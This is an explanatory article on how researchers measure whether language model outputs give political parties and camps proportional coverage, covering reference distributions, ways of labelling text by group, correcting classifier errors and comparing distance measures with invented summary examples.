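# Proportional coverage of political groups in language model outputs: definitions, distances and reference distributions

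## What proportional coverage of political groups means

Coverage of political groups is proportional when each group receives the share of a text, or of a collection of texts, that it ought to have. Researchers use the idea to test whether software that writes summaries and answers questions treats parties and political camps evenly. They count how much of the writing goes to each group and compare the counts with a standard. Choosing the standard is harder than counting, which is mostly a technical problem. The standard could give every party the same share or a share in line with its votes, and these shares rarely match.

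A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) adds that it does so "probabilistically". The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step. A prompt therefore determines a probability distribution over possible answers, and the user sees one draw from it. If a model summarises the same debate twice, the first summary may give a party four sentences and the second only two.

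People now encounter politics in AI-generated text, often without having asked for it. In a survey across nine countries, 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers or summaries in a search engine during the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Deliberate use for elections is much rarer. In October 2026, 8% of US adults were using chatbots for election information, although about half use chatbots for something (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Unrequested AI summaries therefore probably reach more voters than chatbot conversations about whom to vote for.

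### The terms and the four steps

A political group is a party, a family of parties, an ideological camp or one side of an issue, depending on the study. A group's output share is the fraction of the counted output that goes to it, measured in words, sentences, mentions or whole answers. The researcher compares these shares with a reference distribution, which is a set of shares that add up to one. An equal reference gives every group the same share. A source reference takes its shares from the texts the model had to summarise, and an outside reference takes them from votes, polls, seats, survey answers or news coverage.

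The representation gap is a group's output share minus its reference share, so a negative gap means under-representation. Because both sets of shares add up to one, the gaps add up to zero. If one group is over-represented, at least one other must be under-represented, and the gaps cannot show that every group got too little attention.

Every such measurement takes four steps:

1. Choose the groups.
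2. Assign the text to them.
3. Choose a reference distribution.
4. Compute a distance between the output shares and the reference.

The audit in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) shows how much judgement each step involves. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, the researchers asked four search engines and two chatbots, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT, neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for".

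For Europe they chose five groups, running from the radical left to the radical right. To assign text to these groups, they extracted the names of politicians, parties and ideologies, partly by machine and partly by hand, and mapped each name to its group. These groups would have been of little use in the United States, where a neutral question tends to bring up both parties, so there they added questions about election issues and sorted the issues by whether Republican or Democratic voters cared about them more.

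They then compared the counts with equal shares, the previous election's results, current polls and the amount of news coverage each group had received. They conceded that the expected frequencies for a neutral question are not obvious. From these comparisons, they calculated how far each group's mentions were above or below expectation. The final number doesn't show any of these choices, though a different choice at any step could have changed it.

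### Twenty posts, three summaries

The dependence on the reference is easy to check by hand in a small invented case. Summarising is a natural task to use, since Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 34% of people who use chatbots for news use them for summaries.

Suppose a model summarises twenty posts about an election. Ten come from the left, four from the centre and six from the right. The source reference is therefore 50% left, 20% centre and 30% right, and the equal reference is one third for each group. The model writes three summaries, A, B and C. Each summary has ten sentences, and each sentence reports the views of only one group. The table gives the representation gaps in percentage points, in the order left, centre, right.

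| Summary | Sentences (left/centre/right) | Gaps from the source reference | Gaps from the equal reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/1/2 | +20, −10, −10 | +36.7, −23.3, −13.3 |
| B | 4/3/3 | −10, +10, 0 | +6.7, −3.3, −3.3 |
| C | 5/2/3 | 0, 0, 0 | +16.7, −13.3, −3.3 |

How B and C rank depends on the standard used to judge them. C ranks first if a summary should mirror its material, because it matches the posts exactly, while B has one fewer sentence for the left and one more for the centre. But B ranks first if each camp deserves an equal hearing, because its shares are as close to equal as ten sentences split among three camps can be.

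The choice of reference does not make every ranking arbitrary, though. A comes last under both references because it gives the largest camp a share of coverage even larger than that camp's share of posts. A would avoid last place only under an outside reference that leans the same way, such as an election where the left won 70% of the vote, the centre 10% and the right 20%.

### One answer or many answers

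The results in the table are for single summaries. A study can instead pool a model's output over many runs or questions and test whether the totals are proportional. A model can pass this pooled test even when its individual answers fail the single-summary test. Suppose ten users ask a chatbot the same question about the twenty posts. Five get an answer that presents only the left, two get only the centre and three get only the right. The pooled shares match the source reference exactly, but every user got a one-sided answer.

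Chance alone produces a milder form of the same mismatch. If a program picks ten of the twenty posts at random and writes one sentence about each, its split averages exactly 5/2/3, so it favours no group. But a single run produces that split only about 16% of the time. It produces B's split in about 9% of runs and A's in about 4%. One lopsided summary is therefore weak evidence about the program, even though it gives the reader good reason to feel poorly served.

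*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines two related ideals. Distributional pluralism is a match between a model's distribution over answers and that of a target population, so it concerns proportions across many answers. Overton pluralism is the presentation of the whole range of reasonable answers, which a single response can achieve by combining them.

Overton pluralism does not set the share of an answer that each viewpoint should receive, though it is easy to mistake for proportionality within one answer. A summary with eight sentences on the left's views and one each on the centre's and the right's could satisfy it, provided that the single sentences stated those views adequately. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes Overton pluralism, whose target is a set of viewpoints, from distributional pluralism, whose target is a set of frequencies.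 It adds that researchers have to estimate those frequencies from human data, so the reference distribution has its own margin of error.

Whether proportionality matters within a single output or across many depends on the use. Someone reading a summary of twenty posts needs that summary to be proportional, because few people will run the request again to see what else it might produce. Each answer to a multiple-choice question can give only one view, so only the shares pooled across answers can be proportional.

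### What proportional coverage is not

Shares measure how much space a group gets, but not slant or tone, which concern how the text treats the group. Summary C could mock the posts it reports in its three right-wing sentences, and its gaps would still be zero. Damião and colleagues count mentions, so their audit treats hostile and friendly mentions the same. They contrast this with earlier studies of search engines that averaged the political leaning of the linked sources or scored the sentiment of the text. Either kind of audit can find no problem where the other finds one.

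In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) incidentally show how much else about an answer can vary when coverage is fixed. They asked three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash, in May and June 2026) about one party's position on one policy statement at a time, using material from the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Each question specified which party the answer should be about, so the parties' shares of coverage were largely irrelevant. They scored separately whether the answer was faithful to the evidence supplied, whether it added praise, criticism or loaded language, and whether it sounded as certain as the evidence allowed.

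On the German material, the models averaged 98% for impartial wording, though they repeatedly softened the parties' own rhetoric. They averaged 85% for appropriate certainty. The scores fell when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. Counting sentences per party would not have shown any of this.

Proportional coverage is also separate from the opinions a model states as its own. Many researchers give models political questionnaires and, as Damião and colleagues note, often find a liberal or left-leaning tendency. Those tests record which side a model takes when it has to choose one. A model that declines every such question may still write summary A.

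The two subjects overlap in one case, when a researcher asks a model the same survey question many times and compares the distribution of its replies with the distribution among the public. The replies are then the output being counted, and each option's output share is the fraction of replies that choose it. The question has to be repeated because a single reply can't show proportion.

Of these, accuracy is the easiest to distinguish from coverage. C could misreport every post it mentions and still be perfectly proportional. Just before the November 2026 US midterm elections, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. A wrong registration deadline doesn't reduce any party's coverage. A recommendation is a stated opinion, which a chatbot can add to an answer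 that describes all the candidates at equal length. These faults are serious, arguably worse than a gap of ten points, but finding them requires other tests.

### Where the measurement comes from

The idea of checking a summary's political shares predates today's chatbots. Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018), in *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, credit an earlier paper of their own with first posing the problem of fair text summarisation. They argue that fairness matters because posts included in a summary get far more readers than posts left out. They found that different social groups wrote posts of similar textual quality but expressed different opinions, so differences in quality could not justify neglecting a group, and doing so would suppress a distinct view.

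One of their datasets held 2,120 tweets about the 2016 US presidential election, which they sorted into pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral. They defined two standards for a fair summary. Equal representation corresponds to the equal reference, and proportional representation corresponds to the source reference. They declined to say which was better, reasoning that different applications may need different standards.

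Their summarisers copied whole tweets, so every item in the summary already had a group label. Text that a language model composes has no such labels, so Liang and colleagues counted words instead in their broad 2022 evaluation of 30 models, which covered gender and race rather than party. In their example, four generated sentences contain five male terms (such as "he" and "father") and two female ones. The male and female shares are therefore 5/7 and 2/7. The reference share is 1/2 for each, so the gaps are about +0.21 and −0.21.

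Liang and colleagues used equal shares by default, but their method allows for other references. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (2024) defines the test in this general form, as a close match between the mentions of each group and a reference distribution fixed beforehand. Damião and colleagues applied essentially the same count to chatbots before the 2024 elections, using the names of parties and politicians instead of male and female terms. Liang and colleagues warned that such counts can be brittle, partly because writers name some groups explicitly and leave others unmarked. For example, because many people presume that a nurse is a woman, a text may specify a "male nurse" but call a female one simply a nurse.

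## Turning a model's text into a share for each group

Liang and colleagues' 2022 word count is the simplest complete way to turn text into shares. They drew up a list of words for each group. The gender lists have twenty words each, such as "she", "mother" and "niece" for women. The race lists consist of surnames, so "Garcia" counts as a Hispanic mention and "Khan" as an Asian one. A program counts every occurrence of each group's words across all the model's outputs, then divides each count by the total for all groups to get the output shares. The score is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and equal shares.

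The models they tested are long out of date, but the method is still used. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* lists it as one of four kinds of fairness test for large models, where outsiders can usually see only the output. *FairLangProc*, a Python package by Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), implements it as a function that accepts any word lists, including the names of parties and politicians.

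The package's usage example shows how much the result depends on the word lists. Its sample sentences contain two words from the male list and two from the female list, an even split. But they also contain "mother" and "aunt", which are not on the female list. Adding both would change the count to two male words and four female words.

### Which groups to count

Parties are the easiest groups to define, because they have names and vote totals. But a party's total hides disagreement within the party. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences about migrants by whether they expressed solidarity or its opposite, anti-solidarity. They estimate that between 2009 and 2025, 48% of such sentences from the centre-right CDU/CSU expressed solidarity and 27% anti-solidarity. For the far-right AfD, the figures were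 4.5% and 83%. A summary could give the CDU/CSU its due share and still report only one of its two positions on migration.

Counts for each party are also low where there are many small parties, and they can't be compared across countries. Damião and colleagues avoided this by sorting European parties into five families. But a family combines parties that compete for the same votes, so if a chatbot always named one green party and never its rival, the family's share would look normal.

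Left, centre and right are broader still, and their boundaries vary. Some of the datasets in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) have five classes, with moderate and extreme versions of left and right, while others have fewer. A single axis also combines separate disagreements, so a party that wants generous welfare and very little immigration may be placed in the centre, beside parties that are moderate on both. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) instead places parties and models on two dimensions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties' positions.

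Using the sides of an issue as the groups avoids these problems, since a text can argue for or against a policy without mentioning any party. But then the shares don't show whose views the text reports. All the sentences in favour of a policy might report one party's views, even if three parties support it.

### What to count

The unit of counting can change the shares even when the groups stay the same. The four sentences in Liang and colleagues' gender example contain five male words and two female ones, or 71% to 29%. Two of the male words, "his" and "he", refer to the same mathematician, so counting people gives four to two, or 67% to 33%. Counting sentences gives 62.5% to 37.5%, if the one sentence that mentions both sexes counts half for each. The male group's gap from an equal reference is therefore 21 points when counting words but 12.5 when counting sentences.

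Political text offers the same choice. Names are quick to count, but a party that is named once and explained at length scores the same as one that is only named once. Counting words or sentences better measures the space each party gets. Claims are probably closest to what a reader learns, but someone has to decide where each claim begins and who is making it. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) counted statements that news articles attributed to Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump. People identified who "he" or "she" was in phrases such as "he said", partly to check software that did the same job. Whole answers are a sensible unit when each reply picks one option, but a single label for a paragraph about five parties discards most of its content.

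Some sentences belong to several groups and others to none. In the sample that people labelled for Kostikova and colleagues, 7% of the sentences mixed solidarity with anti-solidarity and 20% expressed neither. The shares depend on whether a researcher splits a mixed sentence between the groups, counts it in full for each or leaves it out. Models are also bad at recognising mixed sentences. OpenAI's GPT-5 got an F1 score of 0.81 for solidarity and 0.32 for the mixed category, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed sentences and false alarms.

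### How to assign text to groups

Researchers use four main methods:

- **Word lists** are transparent and cheap, but they ignore context. "Conservative" counts towards the right even in "a conservative estimate".
- **Name extraction** finds the parties and politicians in a text and looks up each one's group. It needs an up-to-date table of who belongs to which party, and it can miss references such as "the chancellor".
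- **Ideology classifiers** are models that read a passage and label it, even if it names nobody.
- **Source matching** works when a model has summarised documents whose groups are already known. Each summary sentence takes the group of the document it most resembles. This avoids judging ideology, but it fails if a sentence combines several documents or if both camps made the same point.

Classifiers learn from labelled examples, and a common shortcut is to label every article with its publisher's political rating. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* justifies this by citing an earlier finding that labels for individual articles differed from the publisher's rating in only 3.11% of cases. That error rate is low for news, but it is weak evidence of how well a classifier would label chatbot answers, which have no publisher. A classifier trained this way may also learn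 to recognise an outlet's house style instead of its politics.

Text that isn't political can also be given a leaning label. In one news dataset where every article had such a label, the best available detector of political text classified only 33% of the articles as political. Either the detector missed many political articles or many of the articles had no leaning to label.

### What labelling errors do to the shares

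Suppose a model's output is 70% left and 30% right, and a classifier labels 80% of each side's sentences correctly. Out of 100 sentences, it correctly labels 56 as left (80% of 70) and wrongly labels another 6 as left (20% of 30). The measured split is 62% left and 38% right, so a 40-point difference is measured as 24 points. At 80% accuracy, any difference between two groups shrinks to 60% of its true size. At 90% accuracy it shrinks to 80%, and at 50%, where the classifier is guessing, it disappears.

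Errors like these make a lopsided model look closer to an equal reference. Against a source reference, the effect depends on whether people or the classifier labelled the sources. Suppose the sources are also 70/30. If people labelled them correctly and the classifier labelled only the summary, a proportional summary appears to under-represent the left by 8 points. If the classifier labelled both with the same error rates, that false gap disappears, but a real gap of 10 points would be measured as 6.

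Unequal errors can be worse, because they can produce a gap where none exists. If a classifier mislabels 10% of left-wing sentences as right-wing and 30% of right-wing sentences as left-wing, an evenly divided text comes out as 60% left and 40% right.

### How accurately models label political text

On average, the best models label political text about as well as people do. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites studies in which GPT models matched or beat paid crowdworkers, and one in which GPT-4 labelled political stance more consistently than people. Kostikova and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the open model gpt-oss-120B matched human labels about as well as individual people did. The people often disagreed with each other, so this is a modest standard.

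The average also hides differences between parties. Kostikova and colleagues checked cases where models had wrongly found anti-solidarity in speeches given after 1990. In 24 of the 27 Qwen-2.5 errors they checked for the left-wing party Die Linke, the model had attributed to the speaker a view that the speaker was only reporting. This explained only 2 of the 29 errors for the CDU/CSU. Die Linke's speakers may have spent more time describing positions they opposed.

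These errors accumulate in each party's share. In the combined labels of three models, 12.6% of Die Linke's sentences on migrants were anti-solidarity. A statistical correction based on human labels for a sample of the sentences lowered that figure to 2.1% and raised the CDU/CSU's from 20.8% to 27.1%. The uncorrected labels therefore made the two parties look more alike than they probably are, although nobody has labelled all the speeches by hand to confirm this.

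Other papers also find that accuracy varies by party, but they differ on which parties it is lowest for. *ParlAI Vote* (2025) tested how well models predict votes in the European Parliament from members' speeches, and found the largest drops in accuracy for two right-wing groups. The models often treated those members' criticism of a proposal as a wish to improve it, and predicted a vote in favour. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also predicted votes in that parliament, but found higher accuracy for the same two groups than for the Greens and the far left. Accuracy was highest for the liberal centre, at 88% for GPT-4o.

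A party's name alone can change the label. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and inserted different party names into each. They had two GPT and two Llama models, all now outdated, label each statement positive, neutral or negative. Adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely than with no name, and adding the far-right FPÖ's name made it 15.9 points less likely. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only those two parties' names had affected human coders' labels, but the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties also affected the models' labels. Removing names before classification avoids the problem, but it also removes context that may be needed to understand a vague sentence.

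Small models can also label strong views as more neutral than they are. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models label 280 tweets about abortion, of which 67.5% were opposed to it. With a plain prompt, the models labelled only 28% to 44% of the tweets as opposed, and none of three alternative prompts fixed this. These models have only seven billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models.

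Checking that a classifier gets the right total on a test set is not enough for any audit. In Kotte's test on hate speech, one model labelled 43.0% of tweets as hateful, exactly the true figure. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others, and the two kinds of error happened to cancel out. They would not have cancelled in a collection with a different share of hateful tweets.

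Chatbot answers may be harder to label than the partisan texts in most of these tests. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) found that models and people agreed on how an article's tone related to its ideology on partisan topics. But it warns that a model relying too heavily on this link will misclassify balanced articles whose tone suggests the wrong ideology. Chatbots often write about politics in an even tone, which leaves few such cues.

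### Correcting the shares

A researcher who knows a classifier's error rates can reverse the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The true-positive rate is the fraction of a group's text that the classifier assigns to that group. The false-positive rate is the fraction of all other text that the classifier assigns to that group. In the 70/30 example, the left's corrected share is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70. The method also works for more than two groups, but the researcher then needs to know how often the classifier mistakes each group for each of the others.

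People have to label a sample of the text to estimate these rates, so the result is only as precise as the sample allows. Lee and colleagues give the example of a classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30%. If the measured share is 30%, the corrected share is zero, because false positives alone would produce that figure. It takes about 200 hand-labelled examples to narrow the uncertainty to a range of less than ten percentage points.

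The correction works badly with a weak classifier. At 80% accuracy, the formula divides by 0.6, so a one-point error in the measured share becomes 1.7 points. At 60% accuracy, it divides by 0.2, and the same error becomes five points. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) applied the correction in *AuAu*, an audit of 17 models for authoritarian views. They estimated that Grok 4.1 Fast gave authoritarian responses 52% of the time in open-ended answers to questionnaire statements, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% to 100%. Reporting this uncertainty is better than giving a precise but wrong number, but intervals this wide can't be used to rank many models.

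Correcting one model's results with error rates measured on another can be worse than not correcting them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions, using other models as judges. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better. An audit that compares chatbots should therefore check the classifier on a hand-labelled sample from each one, even though this costs more.

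The correction is also unreliable for very small parties. Suppose a party has 1% of the output, and the classifier has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The party's measured share is about 2.8%, mostly from other parties' text. If the hand-labelled sample suggests a false-positive rate of 3% instead of 2%, the corrected share falls below zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of rare events in police crash reports, warns that for categories with a frequency near one in a thousand, "the corrected count becomes meaningless" unless false positives are almost absent. It is probably better to have people read every passage the classifier assigns to such parties.

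The error rates must also be calculated over the same unit that the audit counts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that when a measurement gives more weight to content that more people see, the correction will be wrong if errors are more common in that content. Similarly, in an audit that counts words, an error rate averaged over sentences will be too low if the classifier makes more errors on long sentences.

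### Hostile mentions, prominence and refusals

Even with perfect labels, the shares depend on what counts as coverage. A count of names assigns the sentence "The left's tax plan will ruin the country, said the leader of the right" to the left, while a count of attributed claims assigns it to the right. A text full of such sentences would appear to be dominated by either side, depending on the method. The remedy is to count a group's own views separately from what others say about it, and hostile mentions separately from the rest. This requires a classifier that can tell who is speaking, which the models failed to do for Die Linke's speeches.

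Unweighted shares also don't reflect prominence. Suppose an answer has six sentences, the first three about one party and the last three about another. An unweighted count gives each party 50%. If the first sentence has a weight of six, the next five and so on down to one, the first party gets 71%. Readers probably pay more attention to what comes first, but any particular set of weights is a guess. It is safer to report the unweighted shares, along with how often each party comes first over many answers.

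Refusals are easy to overlook when calculating shares because they don't name a group to count. Suppose a chatbot is asked "Who should I vote for?" 100 times. It declines 90 times, recommends a left-wing party 8 times and recommends a right-wing party twice. The left-wing party gets 80% of the recommendations and the right-wing party 20%, but their shares of all replies are only 8% and 2%. Reporting only the shares of recommendations hides how rarely the chatbot recommends a party, while reporting only the shares of all replies obscures how one-sided its recommendations are.

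Uneven refusals can also hide a gap in coverage. If a chatbot answers every request to explain one party's programme but refuses 40% of the requests about another's, its completed answers may all be equally long and fair. An audit that scores only those answers would then find no difference. Counting each refusal as an answer with zero words about the party would reveal the gap.

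## Measuring the distance between output and reference

Once a researcher has assigned the text to groups and chosen a reference, each group has a representation gap. A distance combines these gaps into a single number that can be used to rank summaries or models. Every distance described here is zero when the output matches the reference exactly, as summary C matches the source shares, but the distances rank mismatches differently. Two more invented summaries of the same twenty posts illustrate this. Summary D has four sentences on the left, two on the centre and four on the right (4/2/4), and summary E leaves out the centre (7/0/3).

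### Total variation distance and the largest gap

Write p for a group's output share, r for its reference share and Σ for a sum over all groups. Then:

total variation distance = ½ × Σ |p − r|

Summary A's gaps from the source shares are +20, −10 and −10 points, so its distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.20. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced sentence counts twice, as a surplus for one group and a shortfall for another. The result is the share of the text that would have to change groups to match the reference. For A, that is two of its ten sentences, which would have to switch from the left, one to the centre and one to the right. The distances from the equal reference are 0.37 for A, 0.17 for C and 0.07 for B.

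The largest single gap is an even simpler measure. It uses only the group with the biggest absolute gap. For A, that is the left's 20 points, which equals the total variation distance. The two measures are always equal with three groups because the gaps add up to zero, so one group's surplus or shortfall must balance the other two combined.

With more groups, the two measures can give different values. Suppose ten parties each deserve 10% of the coverage, but five governing parties get 12% each and five opposition parties get 8% each. The largest gap is 2 percentage points, while the total variation distance is 0.10. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, describes total variation as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Here an event can be any combination of groups, such as all the governing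 parties. Total variation therefore detects a bias towards a bloc of parties that the largest single gap can miss.

### Ratios instead of differences

Both measures treat ten extra points the same whether they go to a group that deserved 20% or one that deserved 50%. Kullback-Leibler divergence uses ratios instead:

KL divergence from p to r = Σ p × ln(p / r)

The divergence is the average strength of the evidence, per sentence, that the text came from shares p rather than shares r. Using natural logarithms and the source reference, A's divergence is 0.085. B and D are both 0.10 away in total variation, but B's divergence is 0.032 and D's is 0.026. B gives its extra sentence to the centre, which should have had two, and D gives it to the right, which should have had three. B's divergence is higher because the centre's surplus is larger relative to its due share.

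The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, warn that swapping the two could change a study's conclusion. For example, the order determines whether E or a summary split 1/4/5 is further from the source. Measured from output to source, the divergence is 0.37 for the 1/4/5 summary and 0.24 for E. Measured from source to output, it is 0.51 for the 1/4/5 summary and infinite for E, because the formula divides the centre's 20% share in the source by its zero share in E.

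Zeros are common in political counts, since short answers often leave out small parties. One remedy, which *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) analyses, is to add a small constant to every group's count before computing the shares. But the divergence then depends heavily on the constant. Adding 1 to each of E's counts makes its divergence from the source 0.08, while adding 0.1 makes it 0.44. Measuring from output to source avoids the problem for omitted parties, because a share of zero contributes nothing to the sum. The divergence in this direction is infinite only if the output covers a group whose reference share is zero, such as a party that won no seats.

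Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinities in both directions. It compares each distribution with their average, m:

JS divergence = ½ × (KL divergence from p to m) + ½ × (KL divergence from r to m)

*UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate random draws, notes that this divergence is symmetric, never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69) and works even if the two distributions have no category in common. A scores 0.022 and E scores 0.078, even though they are equally far from the source in total variation. E omits a group entirely, while A only shortens its coverage. Some studies, including *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), report the square root, which they call the Jensen-Shannon distance. A's distance would be 0.148, so readers comparing studies need to check which version each one used.

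### When the order of the groups matters

These measures ignore the order of the political groups, so they would not change if the centre were a third camp unrelated to the left or the right. Wasserstein distance takes the order into account by measuring the smallest total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where each move counts as the share moved multiplied by how far it goes. According to *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026), political scientists have used it since Lupu and colleagues introduced it to the field in 2017, mostly to compare the views of citizens with those of their representatives.

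Suppose the left is at 0, the centre at 1 and the right at 2. Changing the source shares into B means moving one tenth of the text from left to centre, which gives a distance of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Changing them into D means moving one tenth from left to right, which gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. D is therefore twice as far from the source as B, although one sentence in ten moves in both cases.

For groups on a line, the distance can be calculated by adding up each distribution's shares from one end and summing the absolute differences between the running totals. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this shortcut to survey answers on a ten-point scale. The source's running totals are 0.5 and 0.7 (the last is always 1), and A's are 0.7 and 0.8, so A's distance is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30. When groups are evenly spaced, the largest possible distance grows with the number of groups. Researchers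 often divide by that maximum, which is 2 here, to get a figure between 0 and 1. The OpinionQA alignment score, which compares models' survey answers with the public's, is based on this distance.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) points out that total variation is the special case of Wasserstein distance in which any two different answers are equally far apart. It uses Wasserstein distance for answers with a natural order, such as "agree" to "disagree", and total variation for the rest. The choice is harder for political parties because they can only be partly ordered.

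Spacing the groups evenly is also an assumption. If the right in the example were a far-right party at 4 instead of 2, D would be four times as far from the source as B. Expert surveys such as Chapel Hill can supply positions, and Wasserstein distance also works in two or more dimensions. But the positions have to reflect the disagreement that matters. Parties that are close together on a single axis may still disagree sharply about immigration, and a model could replace one with the other while barely changing the measured distance.

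Wasserstein distance may also be the wrong measure for parties even when their positions are accurate. If a chatbot ignores the Greens and gives their share to the Social Democrats, the distance is small because the two parties have similar positions. That is reasonable if the aim is to expose readers to the right spread of opinion. But if each party has its own claim to coverage, as parties competing for the same voters would surely insist, total variation is the better choice.

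### Indices for votes and seats

Political scientists faced the same problem much earlier when comparing parties' seat shares with their vote shares. Their standard measures apply directly if output shares replace seat shares and reference shares replace vote shares. *Proportionality, Disproportionality and Electoral Systems* (Gallagher, 1991) compares six of these measures, three of which are useful here.

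The Loosemore-Hanby index is total variation distance expressed in percentage points, so A's distance of 20 points can be compared with index values for elections. In Gallagher's figures for elections between 1979 and 1989, the index averages 20.0 for the United Kingdom, the highest of the countries covered, and 1.4 for West Germany, the lowest.

Gallagher's own least squares index, now usually called the Gallagher index, squares the gaps before adding them:

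Gallagher index = √(½ × Σ (p − r)²)

The Gallagher index gives more weight to a few large gaps than to many small ones. Gallagher compares two hypothetical elections. In the first, one party gets 64% of the seats for 60% of the votes, and its only rival gets 36% for 40%. In the second, four parties each get 16% of the seats for 15% of the votes, and four more each get 9% for 10%. The Loosemore-Hanby index is 4 in both elections, but the Gallagher index is 4 in the first and 2 in the second.

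The Sainte-Laguë index divides each squared gap by the share the party should have had:

Sainte-Laguë index = Σ (p − r)² / r

The Sainte-Laguë index is 0.67 in both of those elections if the shares are in percentages, because it depends on each party's ratio of seats to votes. The large over-represented party and the four small ones all have seat shares about 7% above their vote shares, and the others all fall 10% short. When parties' ratios differ, the index can give very different results from the other two. Gallagher compares a party that wins 55% of the seats with 50.1% of the votes and one that wins 5% with 0.1%. The gap is 4.9 percentage points in both cases, but the small party adds about 500 times as much to the index. A fringe party that a chatbot named in one answer out of twenty would have a similar effect. If a party with no votes gets any coverage, the index is infinite.

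Statisticians call the same formula the chi-square divergence, and *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) uses it to compare models' answers with those of human experts. The table gives the measures for the five summaries as fractions, all calculated against the source reference.

| Summary | Total variation, largest gap | KL (output to source) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein | Gallagher | Sainte-Laguë |
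|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (7/1/2) | 0.20 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| B (4/3/3) | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| C (5/2/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (4/2/4) | 0.10 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| E (7/0/3) | 0.20 | 0.236 | 0.078 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Of the five, A and E tie for the worst total variation distance. A is the worst by Wasserstein distance because it moves text all the way from right to left. E is the worst by every measure in the table that uses ratios or squares.

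The choice of index often matters less in practice. Across 82 elections, Gallagher found correlations of 0.97 or 0.98 between all three electoral indices. The indices still ranked some countries differently, and Democratic Audit's *Was the 2015 election the most disproportional ever?* shows that the ranking of British elections can also depend on the index. It argues that the Sainte-Laguë index best fits people's intuitions. Gallagher also considered that index probably the soundest in theory, though sensitive to how the figures for tiny parties are reported.

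One of Gallagher's reasons was a paradox in the Loosemore-Hanby index, which total variation shares. If a two-sentence summary has to cover 68 posts from the left and 22 from the right, giving both sentences to the left comes closest to the source shares. If ten posts from the centre are added, the closest summary instead gives one sentence each to the left and right, although their post counts have not changed. Under the Sainte-Laguë index, giving both sentences to the left remains the best choice.

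For most audits, total variation is probably still the best figure to report first, because readers can understand "a fifth of the text would have to move" without training. Where small parties matter, a ratio-based measure is also needed.

### Keeping every group's gap small

The largest gap is appealing for a different reason, which is that a limit on it applies to every group. *Selecting Representative Bodies* (Revel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2023) uses it to judge methods of choosing a representative body, and calls a method ε-proportional if no candidate's share of voting power differs from their expected share of the votes by more than ε.

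The measure is also the basis of a mathematical theory of proportional output. In *Representative Language Generation*, Peale, Raman and Reingold (2025) consider a generator that receives examples, one at a time, from an unknown "language", meaning any set of valid items, such as all valid snippets of Java code. The generator succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, everything it produces is valid and new.

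A generator could do this while producing only one kind of item, so Peale and colleagues add a condition. At every step, the probability that the generator produces an item from a given group must be within a tolerance α of that group's share of the distinct examples so far. With the shares of the twenty posts and a tolerance of 0.05, the left would have to make up 45% to 55% of the output, the centre 15% to 25%, and the right 25% to 35%. The reference is always a source reference, so if the examples are lopsided, the output has to be too.

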